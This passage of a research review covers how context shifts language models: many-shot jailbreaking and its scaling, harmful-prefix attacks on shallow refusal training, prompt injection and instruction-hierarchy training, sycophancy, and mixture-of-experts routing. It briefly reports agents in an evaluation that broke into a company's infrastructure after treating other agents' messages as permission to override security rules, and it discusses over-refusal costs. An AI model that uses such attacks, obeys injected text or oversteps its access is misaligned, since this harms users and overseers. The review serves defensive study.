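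They also report no significant change in the floor, K, but this is weaker evidence because tests that stop at 30 shots can hardly distinguish a higher floor from a higher intercept. Their scores for written answers ran into the hundreds because they added up the negative log-probabilities of all the tokens. On that scale, two invented curves, 200 × n^(−0.05) with no floor and 100 × n^(−0.11) with a floor of 100, both start at 200 and reach about 169 after 30 shots. At 5 shots they differ by less than 1. With enough shots, the first would approach zero, while the second would never go below 100.

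Written answers raise another problem because the score depends on how likely the model is to produce one exact wording. Even a model that complied with every harmful request would give any particular text a very low probability. Part of the fall in the score may therefore come from the model learning the style of the examples rather than becoming more willing to comply. Yes/no questions avoid this problem, but the training experiments used written answers.

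### Larger models had larger exponents

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents and generally needed fewer shots to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. Anthropic did not disclose the models' sizes, and all of them had gone through reinforcement learning. In the worked example, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the number of shots from 16 to 10, but an intercept about a third higher would bring it back to about 16. A larger model can therefore be easier or harder to shift, depending on how much its starting resistance, measured by the intercept, has also grown.

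The exponent does not always rise with model size. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil and colleagues fit results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the same exponent at every size and a floor that depended on the number of parameters. That formula did not fit the models' learning curves on questions about psychopathic traits.

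Larger models may also need less safety data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than 70-billion-parameter models to reach comparable safety. Arora and colleagues found instead that, among their tiny artificial models, larger ones needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted. Meta measured how often models broke its safety rules and how often they refused harmless requests, not how fast they learned from harmful shots. A larger model could therefore be easier to train to refuse and still learn faster from such shots.

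### A different result with longer training examples

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) challenged the finding that training leaves the exponent unchanged. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mix of safe replies after harmful shots, ordinary conversations and number-sequence tasks. Panickssery also worked on the 2024 study, but the two studies' designs differ in several ways.

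| | Anil and colleagues, targeted training | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Shots in training | 1 to 10 | 8 to 65 for insults, 8 to 49 for harmful questions |
| Shots in tests | Up to 30 | Up to 48 |
| Effect on the slope | Little change | Much flatter, often near zero |

They tested the model on insults and on three sets of harmful questions, one from the same source as the training data. The table gives the share of replies that one judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated appropriate at the largest number of shots (28 for the last set and 48 for the others). In the final column, a slope of zero means more shots had no effect on the score, and a negative slope means they made the harmful answer more likely.

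| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Slope after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 4% | 100% | 0.001 |
| Harmful questions, same source as training | 56% | 98% | −0.011 |
| Harmful questions, second source | 71% | 99% | 0.010 |
| Harmful questions, third source | 79% | 96% | 0.002 |

With no shots, 98% of the replies to the insult prompts were appropriate both before and after fine-tuning. With only four shots, the original model's rate fell to 58%, while the fine-tuned model's stayed at 98%. A safety test with an empty context would not have shown this improvement.

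The exception is the set of harmful questions from the training source, on which the slope stayed negative. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate from that slope that the tuned model would start to fail at around 256 shots, or about 32,000 tokens, but they could not test this because their prompts were limited to 8,192 tokens. The fine-tuning may only have postponed the failure on these questions.

There are at least two explanations for the disagreement with the 2024 study. Ackerman and Panickssery credit their training mix. In half of the examples with harmful shots, they replaced the model's standard message markers with made-up speaker labels, to prepare the model for services that strip those markers from users' text. They report that without these examples, the tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set.

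The number of shots is another possible explanation. Ackerman and Panickssery tested within the range they had trained on, while Anil and colleagues tested with up to three times as many shots as their longest training prompt. A model may learn to disregard ten harmful examples without learning to disregard thirty. However, Anil and colleagues' 2024 tests also included the trained range of 1 to 10 shots, and they reported no separate flattening there. To help settle this, researchers could train one copy of a model on short prompts and another on long ones, then test both at several hundred shots.

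### The cost to helpfulness

Ackerman and Panickssery checked whether the tuned model resisted harmful examples by refusing more of everything or by learning less from any example. The tuned model refused significantly fewer of 200 harmless requests that look harmful than the original model did, and it refused harmful requests at least as often. It also did as well as the original on a task that it could learn only from examples in the prompt, which was to label each digit of a binary sequence as odd or even.

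This suggests that training can weaken the effect of harmful examples without weakening in-context learning in general, though one artificial task is limited evidence. The tuned model also used fewer lists and gave less explanation in long, harmless conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared pairs of replies to ordinary user conversations and preferred the original model's reply in 53% of cases and the tuned model's in 22%.

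Other training has had worse side effects. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested MUSE, which uses preference training to help models resist harmful conversations over several turns. On a standard set of harmful requests, MUSE cut the success rate of many-shot prompts from 63.5% to 25.0% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 39.5% to 14.5% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But refusals of harmless requests on one test rose from 9.0% to 28.0% in Llama and from 19.3% to 25.6% in Qwen.

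Both methods made the same Llama model's answers harder to shift with earlier context, but one method increased its refusals of harmless requests and the other reduced them. Part of this difference may come from the ordinary conversations and learning tasks that Ackerman and Panickssery mixed into their data, although the two studies also used different tests of over-refusal.

### Refusal training acts mainly on the first few tokens

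Context can undo refusal training, perhaps because the training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They gave both versions harmful requests followed by harmful answers, and measured how far the two versions' predictions differed at each token of the answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

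The base models rarely gave harmful replies when their replies opened with a refusal. The Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests, but only 2.1% when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned in pretraining how a text that opens with a refusal usually continues.

Starting a reply with harmful text also made a harmful continuation more likely. Llama 2 7B Chat, the safety-trained version, almost never complied with harmful requests when it wrote the whole reply itself. When it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0%. Meta's testers noticed something similar in Llama 3, which could have difficulty recovering once it had begun a harmful reply.

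Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mainly changes a model's first words because of the training data and the rewards. People who write example answers for training have no reason to start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what the model would write after one. The model can therefore earn a high reward by changing little beyond its first words.

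A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. In half of these examples, the refusal followed a harmful opening of up to 100 tokens. They also included ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. After fine-tuning, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the answer began with 5 harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it began with 40. On a general test of answer quality, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

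Later work suggests that shallowness comes from particular training methods and is not inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with training in stages. Across three models, staged training suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its average suppression score was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard method.

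The shallowness may also be limited to what a model writes. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the markers that normally open an assistant message partway through a harmful reply and examined the model's internal state at those tokens. The signs that the model recognized the text as harmful grew clearer as the reply went on. The model had the information it needed to stop, but its ordinary training had not taught it to use that information partway through a reply.

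### What shallow refusals imply for context

As a model writes a reply, the reply becomes part of its context. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, the first few tokens of a reply determined much of what followed, both when they began a refusal and when they began a harmful answer. To overcome safety training, earlier text in a conversation may therefore only need to change the opening of the reply, since refusal training has had much less effect on the rest.

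Harmful shots seem able to make a model represent a harmful request more like a harmless one. Chen and colleagues examined the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last token before the reply. As they increased the number of shots from 1 to 16, the state produced by the same harmful request moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to that of harmless ones. The plots reduce a high-dimensional state to two dimensions, and they show that this movement is associated with compliance but do not prove that it causes compliance.

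One safe example can have a strong effect in the opposite direction. When Chen and colleagues added one harmful request with a refusal at the end of the prompt, the success rate in the Llama model fell from 63.5% to 4.2%. The same example at the start of the prompt lowered it only to 58.0%. At the end, the refusal was the last thing the model processed before it replied, much as in the experiments that began a base model's reply with an apology.

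Shallow refusals might also help explain why the exponent in the 2024 study hardly changed. For example, a harmful answer of 100 tokens might have a total score of 200. If safety training adds 10 to the score of the opening and nothing elsewhere, the opening becomes about 22,000 times less likely, but the total rises by only 5%. A curve fitted to the total would mostly reflect the later tokens, which the training didn't affect, so its slope would barely change.

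This explanation is untested, and one observation counts against it. Anil and colleagues describe the rise in the intercept during reinforcement learning as dramatic, and a change to only the opening of each answer might not produce so large a rise. To test the explanation, researchers could fit separate curves to the opening and the remainder of each answer, or repeat the many-shot test on a model trained to recover from harmful openings. If shallow refusals are the main weakness, that model should need far more shots or should level off at a higher floor.

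### Whether the 2024 exponents describe newer models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports an early success against many-shot prompts. Meta says that fine-tuning on safe replies that follow unsafe examples effectively neutralized the attack even at 256 shots, with little or no increase in refusals of harmless requests. The paper gives violation rates for the 405-billion-parameter model but no intercepts or exponents.

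Outside tests of the smallest model in the same series gave much worse results. Chen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 63.5% at 64 shots in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ackerman and Panickssery found that the same model, before they fine-tuned it, insulted the user in almost every reply after 48 shots. Meta's defence may work better in the largest model, or it may not cover the behaviours tested by the outside researchers. Either way, Meta's result can't be assumed to hold for the whole Llama 3 series.

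The models that Chen and colleagues tested through developers' interfaces were more resistant. At 256 shots, success rates were 10.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though the rates for Gemini and DeepSeek still rose with the number of shots. On a different set of questions, the earlier Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers 39% to 73% of the time at 205 shots, depending on the subject.

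These figures are rates, but the power law describes average log-probabilities, so they do not give an exponent directly. Treating each rate as a single probability and setting K to zero gives a rough estimate. For Claude 2.0, the rise between 32 and 205 shots gives exponents of about 0.7 to 1.0 across the four subjects tested. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rise from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256 gives about 0.2. The difference could come from size, training or the choice of questions, and it is large enough to make the 2024 values a poor guide to other models.

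The general pattern has held up better than the specific numbers. More harmful examples still tend to make harmful answers more likely, even in models with much lower starting rates, but the claim that training cannot flatten the curve no longer holds for every model and range of shots. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 are no longer current. A low success rate at 256 shots could reflect a high intercept, a small exponent or a high floor, and only a high floor would protect a model at any context length.

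Combining studies will not easily fill the gap. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews this kind of evidence, notes that most studies cover only two to five model sizes or mix different model families, and that they define a model's level of safety differently. Developers could answer the question more directly by publishing scores at each number of shots for successive versions of one model, along with the number of shots used in its safety training.

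## Training models to rank instructions and weigh evidence

Refusal training concerns the content of a request. Training to follow instructions must also address their source, because emails, web pages and program outputs can contain instructions too. A model that has learned to follow instructions in text may obey a sentence in a document that its user only wanted summarized. Attackers exploit this by hiding commands in such text, a technique called prompt injection. Models can also follow instructions from the wrong source when there is no attacker. In 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override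 the security rules in their system messages.

Instruction tuning can also make a model less attentive to context. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few of the instructions in three tuning datasets depended on the context, and suggests that models trained on them learn to give the user's text less weight. Training data with more context can have the opposite effect. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with more supporting text made them more accurate when the context at test time was right, but generally less robust when it was missing or contradicted the correct answer. Whether instruction tuning makes a model more or less attentive to context depends on what the training examples reward.

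### How instruction-hierarchy training works

AI companies try to solve the problem by teaching models whose instructions take priority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early form of the ranking now in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, but the early form had no separate level for application developers. In an example from OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a developer tells a mathematics tutor not to give away answers, and a user asks for just the answer. The tutor should follow the developer's instruction and give a hint.

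*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the rule as a procedure. It starts with all possible replies and goes through the roles from highest rank to lowest. At each role, it keeps only the replies that satisfy that role's instructions. If none would remain, it skips those instructions. In the tutor example, a user's request for Spanish narrows the replies to hints in Spanish. A request for the answer would leave no replies, so the model ignores it.

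Taken literally, the rule would also make the model ignore the request for Spanish if the user made both requests in one message. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) instead train the model to reject only the conflicting part and act on the rest.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and put the pieces in messages of different rank. They then trained the model to reply as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they generated attacks and trained the model to reply as if it had never received them, or to refuse if it had no other way to proceed. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool output as conflicting.

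The new model was up to 63% more robust on the main tests than a comparison model that had the same kind of training without these examples. It was also up to 34% more robust against kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of training, including jailbreaks. However, it did worse on two tests of harmless requests designed to resemble attacks.

### Newer results and their costs

Guo and colleagues trained a newer model, GPT-5-Mini, with reinforcement learning. Each task begins with a high-ranking instruction that a short program can check, such as answering only yes or no. A second model then writes a lower-ranking message meant to break that instruction, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it based on the result. Training rewards GPT-5-Mini for following the high-ranking instruction. The tasks are deliberately easy, because a model might fail a hard task through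 lack of ability and not because it followed the wrong instruction.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Success rate of human attackers who could revise their attempts | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Unsafe replies with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

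The last two rows show a small decline in performance in ordinary conversation. How much the model over-refused depended on the training mix. Guo and colleagues had included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. When these requests were left out of training, average robustness rose a little further, to 95.7%, but the score for answering harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. The model that refused too much would therefore have scored higher on a test of robustness alone. The robustness also has limits, since an attacking model trained specifically against the finished GPT-5-Mini gradually succeeded more often.

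Chen, Kariyappa and their colleagues found that two existing training sets, from OpenAI and NVIDIA, contained no conflicts between whole tasks. They therefore built 9,544 examples in which each of two messages contains an instruction to process the other. For example, the system message might be an instruction to put the user's message inside tags, while the user's message is an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The model has to follow the system message and treat the user's message as text to process.

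Chen and colleagues measured resistance by dividing performance with a conflict by performance on the same task without one, so that a model doesn't score higher simply for being better at the task. After DPO on these examples, the ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 in Gemma4-12B-it, averaged over tests unlike the training data. Average performance on tasks without conflicts rose by 1.7 points in Qwen and fell by 1.1 in Gemma. In a few cases the ratio exceeded 100%, meaning that a model did better with a conflict than without one. They interpret this as a sign of over-defence. They did not test attacks designed against the trained models.

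### Plain instruction following compared with conflict training

Zheng and colleagues tested more directly whether emphasizing instruction following itself makes a model more easily influenced by its context. They started with about 7,000 examples that put a constraint, such as a required format, in the system message and a task in the user message. They trained one copy of each model only on compatible pairs, and another on a set of the same size in which Claude Sonnet 4 had rewritten half of the user messages to conflict with the constraint. They trained both copies using reinforcement learning and a prompt instructing the model to give the system message precedence.

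The first three results columns show accuracy on a separate test of conflicting instructions. The last three show how often the models complied with harmful requests when the system message contained safety rules. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Conflicts: before | Plain training | Conflict training | Harmful requests: before | Plain training | Conflict training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
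| Qwen3-4B | 34.3 | 42.4 | 57.2 | 73.3 | 61.5 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 54.0 | 63.5 | 64.1 | 58.0 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.8 | 53.0 | 66.0 | 49.6 | 41.1 | 31.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 20.0 | 22.1 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 94.5 | 71.1 |

Plain training made the Qwen3 models somewhat better at resisting conflicting user instructions, perhaps because following a constraint in the system message is also practice in obeying system messages. But plain training made Phi-4-mini, a small model specialized in mathematics, comply more with harmful requests. Adding conflicts to the training data improved all eight results, though the gain did not grow steadily with size among the Qwen3 models.

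Conflict training made Phi-4-mini more responsive to both ordinary requests and injected commands. On a test of prompt injection, its rate of correct replies to ordinary requests rose from 33% to 72%, but the success rate of injected commands also rose, from 40% to 58%.

A low rate of harmful compliance can be misleading if the model also fails to answer most harmless requests. When Zheng and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on conflicts without letting it reason before answering, it complied with only 0.15% of harmful requests but answered only 12.8% of harmless ones. The version that reasoned answered 96.4% of the harmless requests.

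A newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, needed little training. Telling it to reason about the relationship between the two messages, with the system message taking precedence, raised its accuracy on conflicts from 71.1% to 91.0%. Conflict training added only another 1.5 points. These experiments measure success rates, not logits, so they do not show whether training weakened the effect of low-ranking text or widened the margin in favour of the original task.

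### The same text as an example and as a document

How a model treats a text may also depend on whether the prompt presents it as behaviour to continue or as information to consult. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested this by presenting the same harmful text in two ways. They used sets of eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports. In one condition, the advice appeared as an assistant's answers to earlier questions, followed by a new question. In the other, the same answers appeared as excerpts from documents. The 64 test questions ranged from wishes to philosophy, to show whether the recklessness had spread beyond its original subject.

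In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate of misaligned answers was 30.0 percentage points higher with finance examples than with finance documents, and 31.6 points higher with sports examples than with sports documents. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. Removing the test questions close to finance or physical risk barely changed the result. The rate was then 28.6% with finance examples and 1.1% with finance documents.

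Further experiments showed that the effect required both harmful content and a cue to continue it. The question-and-answer layout had no effect when the prompt labelled the answers as negative examples. But when the prompt asked the model to continue in the style of the finance documents, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68%. The same request produced no misaligned answers when the documents contained safe advice of matched length.

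Models differed in how much the apparent source of advice affected their answers. Liu and colleagues placed the finance advice either in the model's own earlier messages or in tool output, then asked the model to continue in the same way. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time when the advice seemed to be its own, but less than 2% of the time when it came from a tool. Gemini's rate rose by about 45 points in both cases. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between examples and documents in the first place. Training could explain these differences, but comparing finished models from different developers can't show which part of training would be responsible.

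More examples did not always have a larger effect either. Gemini's gap for finance was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer contexts as the model refused more often. This differs from many-shot jailbreaking, which follows power laws.

A system message that marked the harmful advice as untrusted evidence removed the effect in the cases tested. The researchers put the advice and a request to continue it in the user's message, using two versions of the request and both subjects. Without a system message, 40% to 56% of Gemini's answers were misaligned. With it, the rate was 0 of 105 in all four combinations, though zero in 105 independent trials would still be compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%. The system message both described the text as evidence and outranked the user's request, so either could explain the drop. The researchers did not test attacks optimized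 to defeat it.

### Phrases that give one instruction more weight

A hierarchy does not settle a conflict between two instructions of the same rank. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, used such conflicts to measure pragmatic framing, wording that changes how a request comes across but not its content. They wrote 50 pairs of harmless but incompatible instructions, such as arguing that remote work raises productivity and arguing that it lowers it. They put both instructions in one user message and inserted one of 400 short phrases, such as a claim of authority or a plea of urgency, before the second.

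When no phrase introduced either instruction, the five open models tried to satisfy both in 75% to 97% of cases. When a phrase introduced one of them, the models often followed only that instruction. This happened in 64% of cases for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 60% for the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 44% for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, 40% for Kimi-K2 and 27% for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model.

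Model family mattered more than size in these results, since the two Qwen3 models were influenced to a similar degree even though one is three times as large as the other. Within the Mistral family, the larger model was easier to influence. Geng and colleagues suggest that the smaller one was worse at recognizing social cues, and that Kimi-K2's training to use tools taught it to separate instructions from background information. They tested neither explanation. The results also include only two comparisons within a family, and both pairs differ in version as well as size.

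Nonsense text in the same position led the Qwen models to follow only the second instruction in 42% of cases, and meaningful phrases added only about 20 percentage points. Some of Qwen's apparent susceptibility is therefore unrelated to what the phrases mean. The model families might rank differently if their susceptibility were measured relative to nonsense text.

The models agreed more closely on which phrases work, with agreement between the five rankings at 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The most effective phrases were appeals to reciprocity, claims of status and direct commands to override the other instruction. The least effective were hypothetical framing and appeals to what others do, and the latter fits De Marez and colleagues' result for majority endorsement.

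### Why training only for resistance can make a model stubborn

A user's rank is a poor guide to questions of fact, because the user has authority over the task but may be right or wrong about the answer. One way to reduce sycophancy is to train a model to ignore the user's view. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), for example, pairs a plain question with the same question plus a user's preference for a wrong answer, and trains the model to answer both the same way.

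If the user is wrong in every training example, a model can get a perfect score by never changing its answer, so it doesn't need to learn to assess the user's objection. If the user is right in half of the examples, never changing the answer and always changing it both score only 50%, and the model has to tell good corrections from bad ones to do better. Over-refusal arises in the same way when the training data contain too few harmless requests.

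In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two models debate trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn, producing a branching tree of conversations. Each reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. They then used pairs of higher- and lower-scoring replies for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Some pairs rewarded keeping a correct answer and others rewarded accepting a correction.

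They trained separate copies of each model on only the first kind, only the second, or an equal mix. The results for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent, were as follows.

| Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Acceptance only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resistance only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

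Training for resistance alone left the model almost unable to accept corrections. It also did not help the 70-billion-parameter model keep correct answers on this test, although results varied widely between runs and in some runs the model refused to answer questions. The trade-off was clearer in Mistral-7B, where resistance training raised the rate of keeping correct answers from 25.3% to 64.7% but cut the rate of accepting corrections from 65.6% to 22.4%.

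A test that uses only false claims would miss the harm done by training a model only to resist persuasion. When another model argued for misinformation, the original 70-billion-parameter model adopted it 60.8% of the time, the balanced version 22.7% and the resistance-only version 15.1%, so the resistance-only version looks best on this test. A test that asked "Are you sure?" revealed more because it also recorded accuracy. The original model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% after the question. The resistance-only version's accuracy hardly changed, but it started at only 43.9%, while the balanced version stayed at about 73%.

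Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what determined whether the balanced version of Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer. The probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the proposed one predicted 96% of its decisions. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference. Balanced training thus seems to make the decision depend on something like the truth margin. This works well when the model already assigns the right answer a substantial probability, but would help little when it assigns a wrong answer a much higher one.

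### Whether resistance and acceptance can be separated

Later work suggests that it is hard to reduce sycophancy without also making models less likely to change an answer for good reason. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that methods for reducing sycophancy often also reduced justified changes of answer, even when the training was designed to preserve them. The two behaviours relied on overlapping neurons and attention heads, though the overlap varied between models and tasks. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a position endorsed by the user with how often they adopted the same position from a source described as reliable. Models that followed the user more often also followed the source more often, and methods that made them follow the user less also made them follow the source less.

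Studies also disagree about what counts as stubbornness. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) calls a model stubborn if it keeps its original, correct answer after receiving a deliberately false document that contradicts that answer. Liu and Chu scored the same behaviour as a success in their experiments on instruction tuning. The right behaviour depends on whether the user wants a summary of what the document states or an answer that is true.

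The length of the reply may matter as much as the training. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a model could not finish its reasoning, accepting wrong objections and correcting its own mistakes behaved like a single tendency to change the answer, and suppressing one suppressed the other. When the model had room to reason, the two behaved separately, and self-correction became the larger effect. Tests that force short answers may therefore exaggerate the trade-off between resisting wrong objections and correcting mistakes.

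## Dense models compared with mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has both a total and an active parameter count, and either could be the right one to compare with a dense model's size. Model type alone is a poor predictor of how easily context shifts a model's answers. In Geng and colleagues' study of framing phrases, Kimi-K2 and the two more easily influenced Qwen3 models were all mixture-of-experts models.

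### How routing works

In each layer of a transformer, attention is followed by a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part with many parallel networks called experts. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes the steps. A small network, the router, scores every expert for the current token. The model runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores:

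output = g₁E₁(h) + g₂E₂(h) + … + gₖEₖ(h)

Here h is the model's internal representation of the token, E₁(h) is the output of the first chosen expert, and g₁ is its weight.

Unlike a dense model, a mixture-of-experts model has a threshold at which a small change in context switches which experts it runs. Suppose a router scores four experts at 2.00, 1.01, 1.00 and −1.00, and the model runs the top two, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a slightly different context raises the third expert's score to 1.02, that expert replaces the second, and about a quarter of the weight moves to a different network.

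Routing applies only to the experts, so every attention head still runs for every token. The heads that earlier studies linked to entrainment would therefore stay active whichever experts the router chose.

### Total and active parameters

*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a 30B-A3B model, which has 30 billion parameters in total and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Its computation per token depends on the active parameters, but it needs enough memory to hold all 30 billion.

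De Marez and colleagues found that instruction tuning reliably lowered the worst-case flip rate only in models above 7 billion parameters. A 30B-A3B model has about 30 billion parameters in total but only about 3 billion active for each token, so it is unclear whether the finding applies to it.

The scaling laws for entrainment have the same problem. If they applied to models of up to 30 billion parameters, a dense model of that size would show 53% less entrainment by false statements than a dense 3-billion-parameter model, and 65% more entrainment by random words. A 30B-A3B model, which has 30 billion parameters but activates about 3 billion per token, could resemble either dense model or fall between them.

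### What each count seems to affect

How much a model knows seems to depend partly on its total number of parameters. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families answered more knowledge questions correctly than dense models with the same number of active parameters. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) cites work in which adding experts improved memorization more than reasoning.

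*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares the two counts more directly. It trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to tell true statements from false ones. It compared the probe's error for two mixture-of-experts models with the error expected for dense models of the same family.

| Model | Dense model at the active count | Measured error | Dense model at the total count |
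|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 0.089 | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.056 |

If error falls along a power law between the two dense values, these mixture-of-experts models match dense models of roughly 13 and 15 billion parameters. On a logarithmic scale, both estimates are closer to the models' total parameter counts than to their active counts. However, a model's error at recognizing truth internally may not predict how well it resists a user who disagrees.

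Stored knowledge helps a model resist false context. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) used a fact's popularity to estimate how firmly five models had learned it. When the context contradicted a fact and the models could also draw on their own knowledge, each unit increase in log-popularity cut the odds of following the context by 31% to 40%.

The number of active parameters may matter more for how well a model uses context. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) compared models that predicted their pretraining text equally well. They performed similarly on most tasks whatever share of their parameters was active, but models with a larger active share did better at reading comprehension, where the answer depends on a supplied passage. A mixture-of-experts model might therefore have the truth margins of a fairly large dense model but use the evidence in a document more like a smaller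 one. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies measured both the margin and the push.

### Earlier text changes which experts run

Researchers first thought that routing hardly depended on context. *OpenMoE* (2024) concluded that its routers chose experts mainly by token identity, and called this context-independent specialization. If that were generally true, earlier text could not influence an answer by changing which experts are used.

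Later work on other models contradicts this. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) compared which experts gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, used for the word "apple" in an everyday context and a programming context. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer but less in later layers, after attention had mixed in more information from the surrounding words. The paper suggests that OpenMoE's routers had not trained for long enough. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) also found that token identity dominates routing near the input but not in the middle layers.

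Context can greatly change which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses for the same word. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared how a small research model routed "bank" in a sentence about a muddy river and in one about a central bank. At the first two routing steps, only one in seven of the experts used in either sentence was used in both.

A mixture-of-experts model can still give the same answer when it uses different experts. A dense model's internal state also changes when "bank" changes meaning, and both kinds of model need that change to understand the sentence. To establish that routing makes a model easier to shift, a study would have to show that the change of experts itself changes the answer.

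### How a user's opinion acts inside these models

In *THESIS-MoE*, Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test. They measured how far a user's stated belief shifted the answers of three open mixture-of-experts models. They then swapped internal activations between matched prompts with and without the belief to find the components responsible for the shift.

The table shows the findings and how much of the shift each of two corrections removed. The first steered the router towards other experts. The second left routing unchanged and subtracted the part of each component's output that reflected the belief.

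| Model | Attention heads found | Experts found | Push removed by changing the routing | Push removed by editing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 | 5 | 39% | 77% |
| Granite | 13 | 6 | 41% | 60% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 10 | 0 | 23% | 87% |

Hassani and colleagues conclude that sycophancy depends more on what the components compute than on which experts the router selects. Their best evidence is Qwen1.5-MoE, where editing outputs worked well even though the search had found no responsible experts. That model has shared experts that run for every token, and the search could not single those out. Changing the routing also damaged other abilities, cutting school mathematics scores to 68–85% of their original level.

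The comparison depends partly on the quality of the edits. When the researchers subtracted a fixed amount from the same components' outputs, whether or not the belief was present, they removed only 31% to 42% of the push, about as much as rerouting did. A better way of adjusting the router might also remove more. The study included no dense models, so it cannot show whether mixture-of-experts models are more sycophantic than dense ones.

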